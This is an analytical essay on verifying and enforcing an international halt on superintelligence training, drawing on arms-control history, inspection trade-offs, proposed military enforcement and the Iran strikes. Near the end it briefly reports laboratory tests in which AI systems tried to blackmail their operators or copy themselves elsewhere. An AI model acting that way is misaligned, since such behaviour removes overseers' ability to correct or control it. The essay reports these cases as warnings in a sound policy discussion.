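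[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G.

If a leader values building a superintelligence ten times as much as the agreement, and cheating has a 1 percent chance of success each month, inspectors need a 9 percent chance of catching him each month to deter him. If the chance of success is 5 percent a month, they need a 47 percent chance, and at 10 percent they have to be certain of catching him. A leader who expects to control a superintelligence would value it very highly, so the other parties would have to watch him extremely closely. One who expects it to kill him would give it a negative value and would comply even without inspectors.

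In principle, inspectors could be thorough enough to deter almost anyone from cheating. But thorough inspectors also learn other things, such as where a country's defences are weak. If they learn enough, their own government may do better by attacking or building up its forces than by keeping the agreement. Inspection must therefore be strict enough to deter cheating without revealing information the other side can exploit, and sometimes no level of inspection does both. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. They find that without it, an agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

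Inspections can expose embarrassing secrets. Britain opposed inspections of its forces in the early 1930s partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the head of the navy worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard".

The INF Treaty negotiations are a more hopeful example. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors into almost any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept the proposal either, since it would have let Soviet inspectors into some of the most sensitive American factories. In the second round of talks, the two sides agreed on much narrower access. At a factory that made both banned and permitted missiles, a sensor at the exit would show whether a missile was banned without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. The Soviet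 Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments judged the check good enough.

### Where AI falls

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and try to explain why this trade-off is harsher for some than for others. In their account, it depends on two factors. The first is how easily outsiders can tell the military version from the civilian one, because inspectors need to look more closely if the two are alike. The second is how widely the economy and the armed forces use the technology, because wider use means inspectors will see more secrets.

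| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements were easiest | Warships and combat aircraft: agreements relied on spying or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, and space weapons since 1970: almost no agreements |

The same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors have to go inside to check, but they learn very little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal their industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they did not mention any risk to the country's other defences.

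Space is the closest parallel to AI. The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989, all of which failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Soviets wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, but the Americans refused because they considered it a civilian vehicle. American officials thought only close inspection could settle such questions, but inspections would have exposed too much about their other satellites.

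Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the same category, their "dead zone" for arms control. They expect that only examining an AI system's inner workings will show whether it is military or civilian, and they describe the obstacles to agreement as insurmountable.

Their conclusion is about limits on military uses of AI, and the halt avoids part of the difficulty by banning large training runs whatever their purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility in a footnote. The great powers of the 1920s and 1930s could have agreed to stop making all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies would have noticed violations easily, but everyone would have had to do without cars and lorries. The halt would be less demanding, because people would keep the AI they already have. But many AI chips would therefore stay in use, which makes inspection harder. Inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden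 training from permitted work in buildings full of other people's data.

The hardest buildings to inspect would be those of intelligence agencies. The US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, has a large data centre in Utah. China would want to be sure that nobody was training a forbidden model there, but the United States would be very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors inside. If the treaty exempted such places, they would be the obvious choice for a secret project.

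A compromise might copy the INF Treaty's inspections. Inspectors could stay outside, check the equipment that goes in, and confirm that the site had too few AI chips, or too little electricity, for a large training run. This might work for a data centre that mostly stores and searches records, but it would not work if the agency needed thousands of AI chips for its ordinary work, which seems increasingly likely.

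### The case for optimism

Baker thinks that AI inspections could be manageable, at least for training that uses thousands of specialised chips. In each branch of nuclear arms control, the strictest inspection system in wide use has had no known major failure. These systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA first inspected only research reactors, then all declared plants, and began to look for secret ones after Iraq's hidden nuclear programme was discovered. Governments also accepted checks that they might once have refused. American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases and counted warheads under soft covers that hid the details. The IAEA spent only about $150 million on verification in 2022, and Baker roughly estimates that inspecting AI data centres would cost governments and companies about the same as nuclear inspections or less.

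Baker's optimism depends on two kinds of preparation. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check what chips have done without exposing the owner's data, and governments would have to set up an incomplete inspection system early so that they could strengthen it when the political mood changed. Two years later, Barnett and colleagues still gave the chip-based methods their lowest grade. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, starting with a weak system is also riskier for AI, because a superintelligence that the first inspectors missed would kill everyone before governments could strengthen the system. Governments had time to learn from Iraq and write the Additional Protocol because Iraq had not finished a bomb.

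In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, propose inspections that would not have to wait for new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would each work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could question staff and read, but not change, the companies' code, internal messages, work logs and records of chip use. Companies already keep most of these records. To find projects elsewhere, the two governments would compare chip makers' production and sales records with the chips they knew about, and check satellite images and electricity use.

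In-house auditors would address the biggest weakness of outside monitoring, because someone who can read the work logs can usually tell what a training run is for. A company would also find it hard to hide a large project from foreign inspectors who sit next to its engineers. Barnett and colleagues thought in-house auditing would take significant effort but did not think it required an invention.

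Choussat and Khoja answer the worry about trade secrets by arguing that AI companies cannot keep them anyway. Researchers change jobs and publish their work, and a determined government can hack a company or bribe its employees. Choussat and Khoja compare their plan to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's warheads, but those inspectors saw covered warheads and not the designers' notes. A government that knows its rival can steal some of its secrets may still refuse to hand over all of them, especially if the AI companies also work for its armed forces.

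The plan has another drawback if the goal is a halt rather than the slowdown Choussat and Khoja have in mind. Inspectors would learn the best training methods, and better methods reduce the number of chips that a secret project needs.

Inspectors inside companies could also miss a project run by the state, much as the IAEA's inspectors in Iraq visited the declared buildings while secret work went on nearby. Choussat and Khoja rely on chip records to detect such projects.

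### If training needs fewer chips

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that governments can find every relevant data centre holds only while training a leading AI takes more than 100,000 chips. They accept that detection gets harder as algorithms improve, and this reply weakens faster than the others. About 13,000 H100s could have trained most of Anthropic's 2026 models. These chips would use as much electricity as 13,000 homes, rather than a city, and Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that one or two lorries of diesel a day could power them. A military base could receive that much fuel without attracting attention.

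Chip records would remain useful longer, but they would have to be more accurate. If the world had 10 million AI chips and inspectors could account for 99 percent of them, a single group could hold the 100,000 missing chips. To rule out a hidden stockpile of 13,000, inspectors would have to account for about 99.87 percent. Baker's proposals depend on a special kind of chip that inspectors can track, so they would fail altogether if ordinary consumer chips became good enough.

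Auditors inside the companies would be least affected if forbidden projects became smaller, because they can recognise such a project from its records whatever its size. But they would see only the companies that let them in, so governments would depend more on spies and informers to find other projects. These sources are useful but unreliable. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme from the United States for years after the Gulf War, and the truth came out when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. A project that needs fewer chips may also need fewer people, which would leave fewer potential defectors.

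## Enforcement by military force

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares propose that several nuclear powers send a letter of warning to a government that is suspected of training a forbidden model and refuses to let inspectors into the data centre. These powers should use force only if everything else fails. On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares add that saving the human race would justify limited military action, or even a war if the other country chose to escalate.

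### What Article XII would allow

The draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies describes the steps before an attack. Once the new agency's council approves a challenge inspection, the host country has 24 hours to open the site. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search anyone who leaves. If the host refuses, the council can call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", Article XII's term for sabotage by hacking, seizing chips, and destroying hardware or buildings.

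Yudkowsky and Soares class such military action as self-defence. They cite Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which recognises a state's right to defend itself, and argue that a superintelligence anywhere would threaten every party so quickly that states may have to act pre-emptively. They say the evidence must be credible and the action necessary and proportionate. Governments should normally try trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council first. The attacker may not annex territory or try to change the regime, and must state publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop.

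These are real restrictions, but they have a large exception for emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". A training run may take only a few months, so a government could call almost any case urgent. A single party may also attack on its own judgement, because the council reviews the action only afterwards. Proportionality ought to rule out an attack over a model just above the 10^24 FLOP limit, since the drafters do not think such a model is dangerous, but the attacker would be the first to decide what is proportionate.

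The legal argument is also weak. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and building a data centre is not an armed attack. Some lawyers think the right extends to attacks that are about to happen, but even that reading is hard to apply to a data centre. Parties to the draft treaty would accept the risk of such strikes when they signed and would promise not to retaliate, but countries that had not signed would have agreed to neither.

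Yudkowsky first proposed enforcement by military force in March 2023, when he wrote in TIME that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. Some readers thought he wanted to use nuclear weapons against data centres. He replied that he meant conventional strikes, that the nuclear risk would come from the other side's retaliation, and that the taboo on using nuclear weapons first still makes sense. He conceded that most international agreements bind only their signatories and that threatening to strike a non-signatory would be extraordinary, but he thought there were precedents, such as Israel's attack on an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

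### Osirak

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor, which Iraq had bought from France, before it had started operating. Israel said that it had acted in self-defence, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The attack shows what a worried government might do, but the condemnation makes it a poor precedent for the legal theory in Article XII.

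Yudkowsky argues that without the strike, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The reactor could have been a source of plutonium. Sceptics answer that its French design was badly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and that French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been there to notice. After the attack, Saddam Hussein put far more people and money into a secret uranium enrichment programme. Inspectors discovered it in 1991, when Iraq may have been only a few years from a bomb.

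Both sides could be right, since the strike may have closed one route to the bomb while making Saddam Hussein more determined to find another. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme, and only a defeated country would have accepted those inspections.

Bombing a data centre might set an AI project back further than the attack on Osirak set back Iraq's nuclear programme. Iraq could enrich uranium with equipment that its own engineers built or bought piecemeal, but a country that lost its AI chips would need new ones from factories that the parties to the halt were monitoring. A strike would do less if those controls failed or if the owner had already moved some of the chips.

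### The false alarm of 2003

Israel had attacked a reactor that existed, but in March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq largely to remove weapons programmes that had ended years before. They had given up on getting a second Security Council resolution, which France had threatened to veto. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 people.

Article XII would forbid an invasion like this because it excludes regime change, but it would not prevent the same mistake on a smaller scale. If intelligence agencies examined 200 suspicious data centres, 10 of which were doing forbidden training, and judged each one correctly 90 percent of the time, they would identify 9 of the 10 guilty sites but also accuse 19 of the 190 innocent ones. Only about a third of the accused sites would be guilty.

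An innocent government could usually clear itself by letting inspectors in, which is the purpose of a challenge inspection. This works when the accuser is willing to believe the inspectors, but in 2003 Washington was not willing to believe the inspectors in Iraq.

Yudkowsky and Soares might accept a high rate of mistaken strikes, because they think missing a superintelligence would be much worse. Someone less sure of the danger would find it hard to accept two mistaken strikes for every correct one.

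### Iran since June 2025

The authors' most recent example is the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, part of a 12-day campaign that Israel began. Soon after the strike, they called it "limited" and wrote that this sort of enforcement is "precedented in the world order". A year and a half later, more is known about what the strike achieved.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran is not known to have a bomb. The strikes would probably count as a success if judged by how much uranium Iran can enrich today.

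But inspectors have lost track of Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium, which they should check every month under IAEA guidelines. The agency's last figure was 440.9 kilograms, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs.

Iran may also have a fourth enrichment plant. It declared one at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, but the bombing began the next day, when inspectors were due to visit, and they have never seen the plant. The IAEA reported in November 2026 that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

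Iran says it is refusing partly because of the risk of more attacks. In a statement to the agency's members that month, it said nobody could guarantee that the United States would not use information from inspections to choose targets. Washington was also offering up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning. Iran may be using the risk as an excuse, but its fear is not absurd.

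The same problem would arise with AI. Under the draft treaty, every party must give the agency a register of its large chip clusters, with their locations, types and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors need this register, but it would also serve as a list of targets. A government that thought others might bomb it would want to leave some chips off the list. The threat of force may therefore make inspections less reliable, though inspections are supposed to make force unnecessary.

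The strike did not stay limited for long. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, under whom Iran had officially forbidden nuclear weapons. Accounts differ slightly on whether this second war has hit Iran's nuclear facilities. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) mentions strikes on them, while The Jerusalem Post reports no major ones since June 2025.

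In June 2026 Iran and the United States reached an initial deal under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The deal did not end the conflict. On 1 December President Trump said, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer". Iranian officials promised to break the American naval blockade, according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026).

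Iran is still in the NPT. In September, members of parliament submitted a bill to leave it, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026), but on 23 November the foreign ministry said it had made no decision (RT's *МИД Ирана* (2026)). Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, which studies wars, describes Iran as keeping one foot inside the treaty and the other near the exit, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb* (2026). The article also reports that the threat of further attacks has emboldened Iranians who want a bomb.

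Iran is good evidence that a great power will bomb a weaker country over a forbidden technology, but not that bombing solves the problem. The NPT can survive an unsolved case like this for years, because ten Iranian bombs would be terrible but would not end the world. Countries enforcing a halt on superintelligence would need to know what had happened to any missing material.

Chips would be harder to move in secret than uranium. Iran's missing uranium weighs less than half a tonne, while 13,000 H100s in their usual servers weigh about 210 tonnes, or about ten lorry loads.

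### Countries that could hit back

In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear site at Yongbyon. American officials expected the bombing to destroy the site, but also to start a war in which North Korean artillery would bombard Seoul, about 50 kilometres from the border. The United States negotiated instead, and no country attacked when North Korea later left the NPT and tested a bomb.

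North Korea had no proven nuclear weapon in 1994, so it was at first protected by the damage it could do in return with other weapons. Syria could do less damage, and in 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in secret. Syria did not retaliate and, as far as anyone knows, never rebuilt it. Israel said nothing in public about the attack for more than a decade, which probably made it easier for the Syrian government to do nothing. Article XII would require a public statement as soon as security allowed, so a government that was attacked could not rely on such silence.

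No country has used force to stop the weapons programme of a state that already had nuclear weapons. The nearest case was in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, when the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites but did not. Nuclear weapons do not protect their owners from every attack. Ukraine has struck nuclear-capable Russian bombers, and India bombed Pakistani air bases in 2025. Neither attack led to nuclear war, but Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, and India did not try to disarm Pakistan. An attack on something that Moscow or Beijing considered essential to its future would be more dangerous.

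The NPT's formal enforcement has the same limit because it runs through the Security Council, where any of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states can veto a response. The council imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran when all five agreed. But in 2022 China and Russia vetoed further sanctions on North Korea, and in 2024 Russia vetoed renewing the panel that monitored the existing sanctions.

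Members of Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed council would have no veto, much as Baruch had wanted in 1946, and Article XII does not require a vote before an attack. This would avoid deadlock, but it would also let each government decide for itself when the treaty authorised it to attack.

### The letter in practice

The letter's effectiveness would depend mainly on who received it. The table assumes that the United States and China both support the halt, except in the last row.

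| Location of the data centre | What the senders could threaten | Probable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A small country with no nuclear weapons and no strong ally | Sanctions, loss of chips, an air strike | It gives in, or a strike delays it |
| A non-nuclear ally of the United States, such as Japan | Loss of American protection | It gives in |
| North Korea | More sanctions, or a strike that risks Seoul and Tokyo | A long stand-off |
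| Russia | Sanctions, loss of chips, sabotage | Uncertain, and a strike could start a nuclear war |
| The United States or China | Retaliation by the other | It ignores the letter |

The proposal looks workable in the first two rows, and the halt would need it there because many countries could eventually build a large data centre. North Korea would be harder. China has had a defence treaty with it since 1961, so an American strike without Chinese agreement could bring the United States and China into conflict. A letter that China had also signed would frighten North Korea much more, because it depends on China for most of its trade.

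On the fourth row, Yudkowsky argues that if Britain, the United States and China believed a large Russian data centre might kill everyone, they would not let Russia finish it, even if they were certain of nuclear retaliation. He wants them to say so well in advance, because he thinks vagueness about what would lead to war helped cause both world wars.

In *The end is nigh*, a review of the book for the Spectator, James Ball (2025) writes that the plan "would stand a huge chance of starting a global thermonuclear war", and mocks the idea that China would not mind an American attack on North Korea. His point about China is a good one. His summary, in which the superpowers strike any country that does such research, leaves out the sanctions and inspections that would come first, though the emergency exception means that a strike might come before them.

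How much nuclear risk is worth taking depends on how dangerous one thinks the data centre is. Let q be the chance that it will produce a superintelligence that kills everyone if nobody stops it, r the chance that bombing it starts a nuclear war, and w how bad that war would be as a fraction of extinction. If the strike is certain to work, it is worth the risk only when r × w is less than q. Suppose the data centre has a 10 percent chance of producing a superintelligence, and count a nuclear war as half as bad as extinction. Someone who thinks a superintelligence has a 95 percent chance of killing everyone should then accept up to a 19 percent chance of nuclear war, while someone who puts that chance at 5 percent should accept at most 1 percent. If the strike would only halve the chance of producing a superintelligence, both limits fall by half.

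This is also why the threat may not be believed. A government that doubts the danger would expect other governments to doubt it too, and might conclude that the senders of the letter were bluffing.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the point of a clear warning is to avoid using force. Libya is some evidence that this can work, since it agreed to give up its nuclear programme nine months after the invasion of Iraq, although sanctions and earlier talks also contributed. But Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, fell in 2011 after NATO bombed his forces, and North Korea's government publicly concluded that he should have kept the programme. Saddam Hussein and Iran's leaders did not comply despite many warnings.

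A letter threatening bombing would go to leaders who think AI will make them stronger, since a leader who agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares about superintelligence would not need one. The threat gives those leaders another reason to want AI. Iranian hardliners now make a similar argument for nuclear weapons.

Some critics of the 2023 article also objected that the proposal is either useless or unnecessary. They argued that if most governments feared AI enough to risk nuclear war, they could also spend trillions of dollars on alignment research, or cut a defiant country off from chips and the internet. This is mostly right, and the draft treaty puts such measures first. But the objection leaves open what to do if they fail, which is when Yudkowsky and Soares would bomb the data centre.

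The same critics imagined China threatening to bomb Silicon Valley unless the United States dismantled OpenAI within six months. They put the chance that Washington would comply at less than 1 percent. American leaders would suspect a bluff, fear that one concession would bring more demands, and probably speed up AI research and hide the data centres. When the deadline passed, China would have to back down or risk nuclear war. Beijing seems unlikely to respond any better to an American ultimatum.

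Force might therefore help the United States and China, the two leading AI developers, hold other countries to a halt that both had accepted, but it could not make either of them accept one or punish either for cheating. After the United States concluded that Russia was violating the INF Treaty, it withdrew in 2019 instead of attacking the forbidden missiles, and was then free to build its own. The equivalent response to a Chinese violation of the halt would be for the United States to resume work on superintelligence.

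## Whether states act before a catastrophe

Nobody could force the United States or China to accept a halt, so both would have to choose one before a superintelligence had harmed anybody. Nuclear restraint came after the destruction of two cities and a crisis that nearly ended in war. Johnson (2026), in *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'*, writes that "we respected nuclear weapons because we saw evidence of their destructive power". People have seen film of flattened cities but nothing comparable from AI. Johnson finished the book no more worried about superintelligence than before.

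Zaidi and Dafoe list the same difference as one reason the 1940s may be a poor guide to AI. They add that the accident risks of AI are harder to grasp than those of a bomb, and can seem "theory dependent, or fantastic".

### From Hiroshima to the first treaty

The few leaders who knew about the bomb before August 1945 did not agree to control it. In a secret note in September 1944, Churchill and Roosevelt rejected a suggestion to tell the world about it with a view to an international agreement. The Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* describes what followed. In May 1945 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told a committee of senior officials that the bomb might be "a Frankenstein which would eat us up". The committee tentatively decided that the United States should stay ahead while seeking agreements with the Soviet Union. At the Potsdam conference in July,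 Truman told Stalin only that he had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

Some of the scientists were already arguing about whether a demonstration would help. Leo Szilard and James Franck wanted to show the bomb's power in an uninhabited place. According to CERN Courier, they feared that the United States and Britain would lose the moral advantage they needed to bring about an agreement if they used it in war. But Edward Teller thought the only hope was to convince the public that the next war would be fatal, and that "actual combat use might even be the best thing" for this (Teller (1945), in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*).

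Hiroshima made people afraid of the atomic bomb, but it also made governments want one. Ten months after the bombing, the United States presented the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which would have been unthinkable a few years earlier. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that the use of the bomb led the Soviet Union to speed up its own programme and Britain to restart one. The American plan failed, and when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, Truman responded by ordering work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. A frightening demonstration of AI could easily have both effects.

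The first treaty limiting the superpowers' nuclear competition, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, came 18 years after Hiroshima. Much of the pressure for it came from a more gradual harm, the fallout from nuclear tests. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, Castle Bravo, exploded with about two and a half times the expected force and spread fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill agreement" on testing that year. Duck of Minerva's *Reframing the Cuban Missile Crisis in (Postcolonial) Time and Space* (2022) credits non-nuclear states and public opinion with building support for the idea through the 1950s, while the nuclear powers were not particularly keen.

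The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped nuclear testing in 1958, four years before the Cuban missile crisis. They had no treaty and no inspectors, and according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), they hurried through many tests before the moratorium began. It lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The United States followed the same month, and in 1962 the nuclear powers conducted 178 tests, a record.

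The moratorium is some evidence against the objection, since rival governments suspended an important weapons activity without a new catastrophe to prompt them. But AI companies would have the same reason to rush through their largest training runs before a ban began, and a ban could also collapse, as the moratorium did when one side decided it needed to test.

### What the Cuban crisis added

In October 1962 the United States blockaded Cuba, where the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles. President Kennedy privately put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Allison, 2022). Glenn Seaborg, then chair of the US Atomic Energy Commission, recalled that after the crisis Kennedy "was more passionately devoted to arms control than any president I have known" (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Limited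 or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)*, 2016).

The best evidence that the Cuban missile crisis mattered is that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, rejected a partial test ban before it and proposed a similar one after it. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) recounts that in September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister proposed banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which could be detected without inspections. Khrushchev refused, saying he would accept only a complete ban. In July 1963 he himself suggested a ban covering the atmosphere, space and the oceans, and negotiators finished the treaty in ten days.

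But other things had changed between the two offers. The Soviet Union had completed a long series of large tests, and its alliance with China was collapsing. *A New Nuclear Arms Race Is a Real Possibility* (Bidgood, 2022) also shows that fear did not lead straight to agreement, because the crisis left so much mistrust that progress on arms control was almost impossible for eight months. Talks on a complete test ban stalled over how many inspections to allow, with Moscow offering two or three a year and Washington wanting more. They made progress again after Kennedy announced in June 1963 that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not.

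Bidgood also points out that the crisis produced no new ideas. Kennedy's officials were already working on a test ban and a direct line to Moscow, and she doubts that the crisis would have affected diplomacy much if these proposals had not been ready. The crisis did give Kennedy more authority with the Senate, which approved the test ban treaty by 80 votes to 19. To win his military chiefs' support, Kennedy had promised them an aggressive programme of underground tests.

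The Cuban missile crisis, the closest the world has come to nuclear war, led to a test ban treaty that let both sides go on developing weapons. Between 1962 and 1968 the American stockpile grew by almost 16 percent and the Soviet one nearly tripled. Kimball and Boese add that ending the visible fallout unexpectedly weakened public pressure for further agreements. Public pressure over AI could weaken in the same way if governments dealt with the harms that voters notice, such as hacking or dangerous chatbots, but did not restrict training.

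The Cuban missile crisis did less to bring about the NPT. Hunt's *The Nuclear Club* traces the treaty to a proposal by Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, at the United Nations in 1958, and attributes the success of the ten years of talks that followed to a series of regional crises and the growing trade in reactors. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, added to the pressure for a treaty. Around that time the US State Department was urging the White House to give nuclear weapons to allies such as West Germany and Japan, according to Arms Control Wonk (2009). President Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defence. Gavin's *Blasts from the Past* credits its recommendations with helping to change American policy and open the way to the treaty.

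The Cuban missile crisis had its clearest influence in Latin America, whose governments had watched the superpowers bring nuclear weapons into their region. Chatham House's *How Latin America helped drive nuclear non-proliferation* (2022) describes how they used the period after the crisis to design their own nuclear-free zone, which the great powers did not impose on them.

The Cuban missile crisis is encouraging for supporters of a halt because it suggests that leaders can learn from a near miss. But Kennedy and Khrushchev knew what they had escaped, because they had the example of Hiroshima and their countries had since tested bombs thousands of times as powerful. After a near miss with AI, people would first have to agree that it had been one. The writer Gwern Branwen made this point when Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved alarmingly in 2023. In a passage quoted under *The myth of AI warning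 shots as cavalry*, he wrote that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", and that what one person considers a warning shot may seem like a minor bug to someone else.

### Bans made in advance

Governments have sometimes banned a weapon before it caused the kind of disaster they feared. Four treaties are the usual examples.

| Treaty | What it forbids | What the great powers kept | Inspections |
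|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Military bases and weapons tests in Antarctica | Their forces everywhere else | The main parties may visit any station at any time |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon | Missiles that cross space on the way to their targets | None for objects in orbit |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Making or keeping biological weapons | Nuclear weapons, and research on defences | None |
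| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons (1995) | Using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently | Lasers for aiming, and for dazzling people temporarily | None |

These cases show that states sometimes act before a catastrophe. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Antarctic Treaty during the Cold War, three years before the Cuban missile crisis. The treaty provided for inspections, which Moscow was refusing almost everywhere else.

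The parties gave up very little, though. Nobody had a pressing military use for Antarctica. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times and is harder to maintain than a missile in a silo. President Nixon gave up biological weapons partly because his advisers thought them unreliable. Lasers that blind soldiers add little to what guns can already do.

A ban can lose support once the banned thing becomes useful. In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years, when hardly anyone could do it effectively. When governments met to renew the ban in 1907, airships and aeroplanes were improving, and France, Germany and Russia did not sign. Italy dropped bombs from an aeroplane in 1911. AI is already far more valuable than airships were in 1907, so supporters of the halt cannot expect the easy conditions that made most advance bans possible.

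The Biological Weapons Convention is only partly an advance ban, since Japan had already spread plague in China during the Second World War. It is also the most discouraging case on the list. The Soviet Union helped found the convention, yet it ran a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The accident should have shown other governments that the treaty needed inspectors, but the treaty still has none.

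### A demonstration that nobody survives

The atomic bombs killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the rest of the world could learn from the attacks. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, an equivalent event with superintelligence would kill everyone, so governments that waited for one before acting would never be able to act. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that governments should ban superintelligence now for this reason.

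This answers the demand for a catastrophe before states act, but it doesn't show that the danger is real. The world would look much the same shortly before an AI disaster as it would if none were coming. People have predicted many catastrophes that never happened, and a government that banned every technology someone had predicted would cause one would ban many technologies. A government would need some other reason to believe the prediction about superintelligence.

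Browne recalls that before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, so they calculated the risk and found it extraordinarily small. No one can do a similar calculation for a superintelligence. Bomb designers could also learn from smaller explosions, because half the energy does roughly half as much heating and shaking. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the damage from AI does not scale this way, since an AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

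### Why a warning might not help

Yudkowsky and Soares advise against waiting for a warning shot, a harmful but survivable AI event that some people hope will persuade governments to act. They say one may come, but they expect an AI capable of killing everyone to avoid clumsy mistakes, so any disaster that people survive will probably involve a weaker system. Observers could then blame the disaster on that weakness. If a terrorist used AI to design a plague, for example, AI companies might say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and ask to build a better system for defending against pandemics.

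Yudkowsky and Soares think people have already ignored several warnings. In laboratory tests, AIs have tried to blackmail their operators or copy themselves elsewhere, and they describe the public response as a collective shrug. Developers could say that the incidents were rare and happened in artificial situations. Yudkowsky and Soares expect each new incident to seem like old news until an attempt succeeds.

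Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is COVID-19. Biologists had warned for years about laboratory accidents, especially in gain-of-function research, which can make viruses deadlier or more contagious. Nobody has established whether a laboratory accident caused the pandemic, but Yudkowsky and Soares think even a remote chance should have been enough to stop the riskiest experiments. Governments mostly let them continue. By 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research, but countries had done little to coordinate. Soares (2022) argues in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* that a ban on this research should have been far easier than one on AI, because only a handful of researchers wanted to do it.

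Commenters on that essay objected that one failure proves little, and gave examples of governments that acted sensibly in advance. Before 2000, governments and companies repaired computers that might have misread the new year's date. In the 1990s, the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons. It also tracks asteroids that might hit the Earth. These are good examples of foresight, but nobody gained by leaving the computers unrepaired or the asteroids untracked, whereas someone would gain, or expect to gain, from breaking a halt. Defenders of Soares replied that he had never claimed governments do nothing right, only that AI is harder than anything they have handled well.

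How much a warning could change depends on what it reveals. Take again the leader who puts the risk of extinction at 5 percent and considers it 20 times as bad as winning is good, and who therefore needs to be 95 percent sure that his rival has stopped. Now suppose something happens that is r times as likely if superintelligence is deadly as it is if superintelligence is safe. By Bayes' rule, the event multiplies his odds of extinction by r, which divides the confidence he needs by the same amount:

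confidence needed = 95% / r.

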